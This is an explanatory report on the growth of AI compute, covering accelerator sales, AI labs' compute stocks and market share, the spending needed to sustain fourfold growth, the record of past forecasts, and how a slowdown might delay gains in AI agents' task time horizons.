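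The stock's growth rate is still falling toward the slower growth rate of sales. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so designers sold about 13.3 million H100e that year. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 33 million, the stock will grow 2.7-fold to 53 million. In 2027 it would grow less than 2.6-fold, even if sales grew 2.5-fold again.

Google's TPUs show how misleading one quarter's growth can be. The computing power of TPUs sold doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which would be 16-fold growth if sustained for a year. Epoch AI's January table put sales in the third quarter of 2025 at about 800,000 H100e, so growth over the full year was 2.5-fold, the same as the industry's. Nearly all of that growth came from more powerful chips, as the number sold barely changed, from about 780,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to 800,000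 a year later. The number had fallen to under 500,000 in the second quarter of 2026, apparently while Google was changing chip generations, so the jump that followed was partly a recovery.

Broadcom reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its third quarter and expected $21.7 billion for the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That 30% increase doesn't suggest another doubling straight away. The figures include networking chips and accelerators for other customers. If revenue doubles in 2027 and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, the total computing power Broadcom ships will grow about 2.6-fold, again close to the industry's trend.

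### How fast the labs are growing

The largest AI developers have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from these figures by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. Because newer GPUs do more computing per watt, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity grew threefold.

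| Lab | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 380,000 (280,000–490,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5 times |
| Anthropic | 210,000 (150,000–300,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (210,000–780,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8 times |

These growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which gave 506,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. By that estimate, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, barely faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI prefers the estimates based on power because they need fewer assumptions.

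Anthropic's 2025 figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reason to understate a competitor's capacity, but Amazon's data centres give the figure some independent support. The two sites that appear to serve Anthropic held the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100 chips, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. The DeepMind figure depends on a guess that the lab uses about half of Google's AI compute.

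The five labs had roughly 6.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including about a million for Meta's AI lab and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI (now SpaceXAI). That was about 40% of the world's running compute if installation takes one quarter, and about half if it takes two.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown even faster, by about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some of this growth came from training for longer, which doesn't require more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but it also reports that runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year, which would explain only about a fifth. Without the longer runs, training compute would have grown 2.8 to 3.4 times a year,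 depending on which figure is right.

A direct count of hardware gives a similar result. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, compares the 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene campus in 2026. By this comparison, the computing speed of the largest training systems grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Labs are unlikely to train a model for much longer than a year, because better methods would make it outdated before it was finished. Once training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute will require fivefold annual growth in hardware.

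### Taking a larger share

A lab can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. If both grow at steady rates,

*share after t years = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t*

In May 2026, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The table compares this with a case in which the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the latest sales trend implies.

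| Years from start | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100%, so impossible |
| 5 | 84% | |

The 20% figure is realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of running compute at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter installation delay, up from roughly 12% a year earlier.

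Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and uses half of that for purposes other than its cloud business, while Meta owns about a tenth. If both keep what they use themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic could together have at most about 78% of the total. On the faster path in the table, they would reach that limit in under three years. They would also have to outbid nearly every company that runs other models, and the price of compute would probably rise long before then.

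Both labs seem to be planning for a larger share. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If all of it were added to what the labs had at the end of 2025, their combined capacity would grow about sevenfold in three years. Investors had completed only the first $35 billion of this financing, for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

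Spending figures for 2026 somewhat overstate the growth in the labs' compute. A lab that tripled its spending but paid 30% more per chip, in line with the rise in rental prices early that year, would get 2.3 times as many chips of the same type. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because most of the labs' compute is under long contracts.

### How much spending fourfold growth needs

Once the labs run out of room to expand their share, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Sales of computing power grow because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more:

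*growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar*

With chips about 30% more cost-effective each year, the second factor is 1.3.

| Yearly growth in compute sold | Yearly growth in spending needed |
|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 70% |
| 2.5 times | 92% |
| 3 times | 131% |
| 4 times | 208% |

If chips improve at their historical average rate, spending would have to triple every year to sustain fourfold growth in compute. At the hyperscalers' recent spending growth of 70% a year, compute sales would grow only 2.2-fold, slightly less than the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI measured. Recent chips may have improved faster than the historical average, or chips may have taken a larger share of capital expenditure. Companies other than hyperscalers also buy accelerators, and some of them increased their spending faster. If better chips explain the whole gap, compute per dollar was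 rising 47% a year, and fourfold growth would still require spending to rise by about 170% a year.

Josh You considers $1 trillion a plausible figure for AI capital expenditure in 2027, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output. If spending then roughly tripled each year, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of today's world output. He concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. Even at 70% growth a year, spending would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030. Investors might accept that if AI revenue kept growing at its recent pace, but this would require far more paying customers than the labs have now.

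### Why some forecasts see enough chips until 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reached a more optimistic conclusion. It examined whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold a year, reaching about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one lab could get about 20% of the world's total, that total would need to be about 100 million.

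The report estimated supply from the growth of packaging and HBM, the scarcest inputs in 2024. It projected that the number of GPUs would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. It assumed a single company would own 10% to 40% of the stock and use about 80% of its chips for training. In the median result, one lab could use 100 million H100e for its largest run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Power seemed likely to run short before chips did.

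The 80% looks too high. In 2025, OpenAI spent only about half of its compute budget on research and development, which includes experiments as well as large training runs. At 50%, the median would fall to about 63 million H100e, still three times what the run needs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, also concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, "if investment is sustained". It estimates that developers could train a model with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by then, while present trends imply 10,000 times. The report only weakly confirms Epoch AI's result, because it relies on an existing study with the same estimate of one company's share, 10% to 40%, as Epoch AI's.

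A simple projection shows how much depends on spending. It starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and ignores retired chips.

| What happens from 2026 | World stock at the end of 2030 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers sell the same computing power each year as in 2025 | 87 million H100e | 4 times |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold a year until 2027, then spending stays flat while chips improve 30% a year | 570 million H100e | 28 times |
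| Sales grow 2.5-fold every year | 2.2 billion H100e | 108 times |

Training compute has grown faster than the 2024 report assumed, so the required stock of chips has risen too. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. By the report's rule, a run of that size needs a world stock of roughly 260 million H100e. With fivefold annual growth, the run would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations and need about 780 million. If spending stays flat after 2027, there will be enough chips for fourfold growth but not for fivefold.

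*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) includes a scenario like the first row of the table, with constant production and no improvement in chips. Its result is higher, at six times the 2025 level, because it starts from a stock equal to one year's production rather than one and a half. Its highest scenario for 2030 is about 80 times the 2025 level. That requires growth of 2.4 times a year, which is still slightly slower than the recent trend in sales.

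Josh You's pessimism and the 2024 report's optimism are compatible because they concern different quantities. He asks whether all of a lab's compute, including what it needs for experiments and users, can keep growing fourfold. The report covers only the largest training run, which a lab can enlarge by using more of the chips it already has. In 2024, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, the largest runs used about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI had 17 times as much compute by the end of 2025. Putting all of it into a single run would alone have allowed almost two years of fivefold annual growth.

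### Longer lead times

Investors may also slow down before chips run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, September 2025) argues that they prefer to pay for a larger system, see how much its models earn, and then decide on the next one, rather than risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Each stage takes longer than the one before because the projects are bigger. A lab can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data centre one or two years, and building a new advanced chip factory four or five.

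Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and they assumed this would grow 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own or rent $1 trillion worth around 2030. But each 2.2-fold step would lengthen the lead time by about four months, so five steps would add delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months. These total five years, which fits the essay's date of around 2035.

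The argument depends on investors waiting for results, and so far many have not. Anthropic, for example, made its huge compute commitments long before it could know what most of that capacity would earn. Builders can also work on several stages at once. The essay forecast Meta's Hyperion campus for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be the world's largest site by January 2028. The argument is more convincing for chip factories, because manufacturers build them cautiously and can't easily speed up construction.

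### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H100 shipments in 2024, as expected in the industry (Epoch AI, 2024) | 1.5–2 million | about 2.7 million, including H200s |
| Yearly growth in new GPU computing power (Epoch AI, 2024) | 1.9–2.9 times | about 2.5 times, for all AI chips |
| CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025, from TSMC's plan to add 60% a year | about 54,000 wafers a month | 65,000–75,000 |
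| Growth in OpenAI's compute spending (Edelman and Ho, 2025) | 2.2 times a year, then slower | about 3 times in 2026, by OpenAI's plan |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, February 2026) | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |

The shipment forecast was clearly too low, since even the low end of Epoch AI's range for H100 and H200 sales in 2024 is about 2.3 million. The growth forecast was more accurate, but its range was wide. It combined a 30% to 100% increase in the number of GPUs with a 44% faster chip, so any annual growth in computing power from about double to nearly triple would have fit it.

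The near-perfect forecast of capital expenditure that Stewart reports was relatively easy, because Epoch AI made it halfway through the quarter and spending had been following a steady trend. Forecasting a year ahead has been much harder, and analysts had to raise their 2026 estimates by half within six months.

Predictions of a slowdown have a poor record in this period. In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in AI computing power would slow and advised a partial shift away from "the dominant strategy of the past decade—more compute". Labs instead kept increasing training compute about fivefold a year. Edelman and Ho also expected a slowdown soon, but OpenAI's spending then sped up. They allowed for another year or two of fivefold growth in training compute through reallocation, and it is too early to judge that part of their forecast.

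The next prediction of a slowdown could still be right despite these misses. All of these forecasts were tested during a boom, when cautious forecasts tend to be too low. Forecasts of a chip company's sales would have shown the same pattern until a few months before Cisco's orders collapsed. The largest buyers also could not, by late 2026, multiply their AI budgets several times without spending more than their existing businesses earned, as companies could in 2023.

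### What slower growth would mean for AI progress

How much a slowdown matters depends on how closely AI progress follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The research organisation METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

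In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so slower compute growth hurts twice. The model leads to a simple rule:

*future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth*

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If the doubling time of a lab's research compute rises from seven months to 14, the time horizon will also take twice as long to double. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month would then take about five years instead of two and a half.

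Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80% reliability seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so those years can't show what happens when only one slows. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after adjusting for how efficiently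 the developers had used their compute.

A more serious objection is that compute may not be the only limit on research. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, better ideas might make up for a lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, considers the view that progress would stall without more computing power for experiments and finds it unconvincing. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years' worth of progress would soon take only two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

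Existing studies suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Even at the low end, a lab with a fixed number of chips could train a noticeably better model each year. Josh You therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Flat spending would still add newer, faster chips to the stock, and existing models could stay in use.

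More compute may not bring proportionate rewards either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as expected from the trend in training compute. If customers will not pay for such improvements, a lab may slow its training runs even while chips are still available.

A lab's researchers could run short of compute before its customers do. In the earlier example, a lab had 60 units of compute for research and 40 for users. If its total grows by half, to 150, while the compute it needs for users doubles to 80, only 70 units remain for research, an increase of 17%. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on that 17% growth, even though the lab's total compute grows three times as fast.
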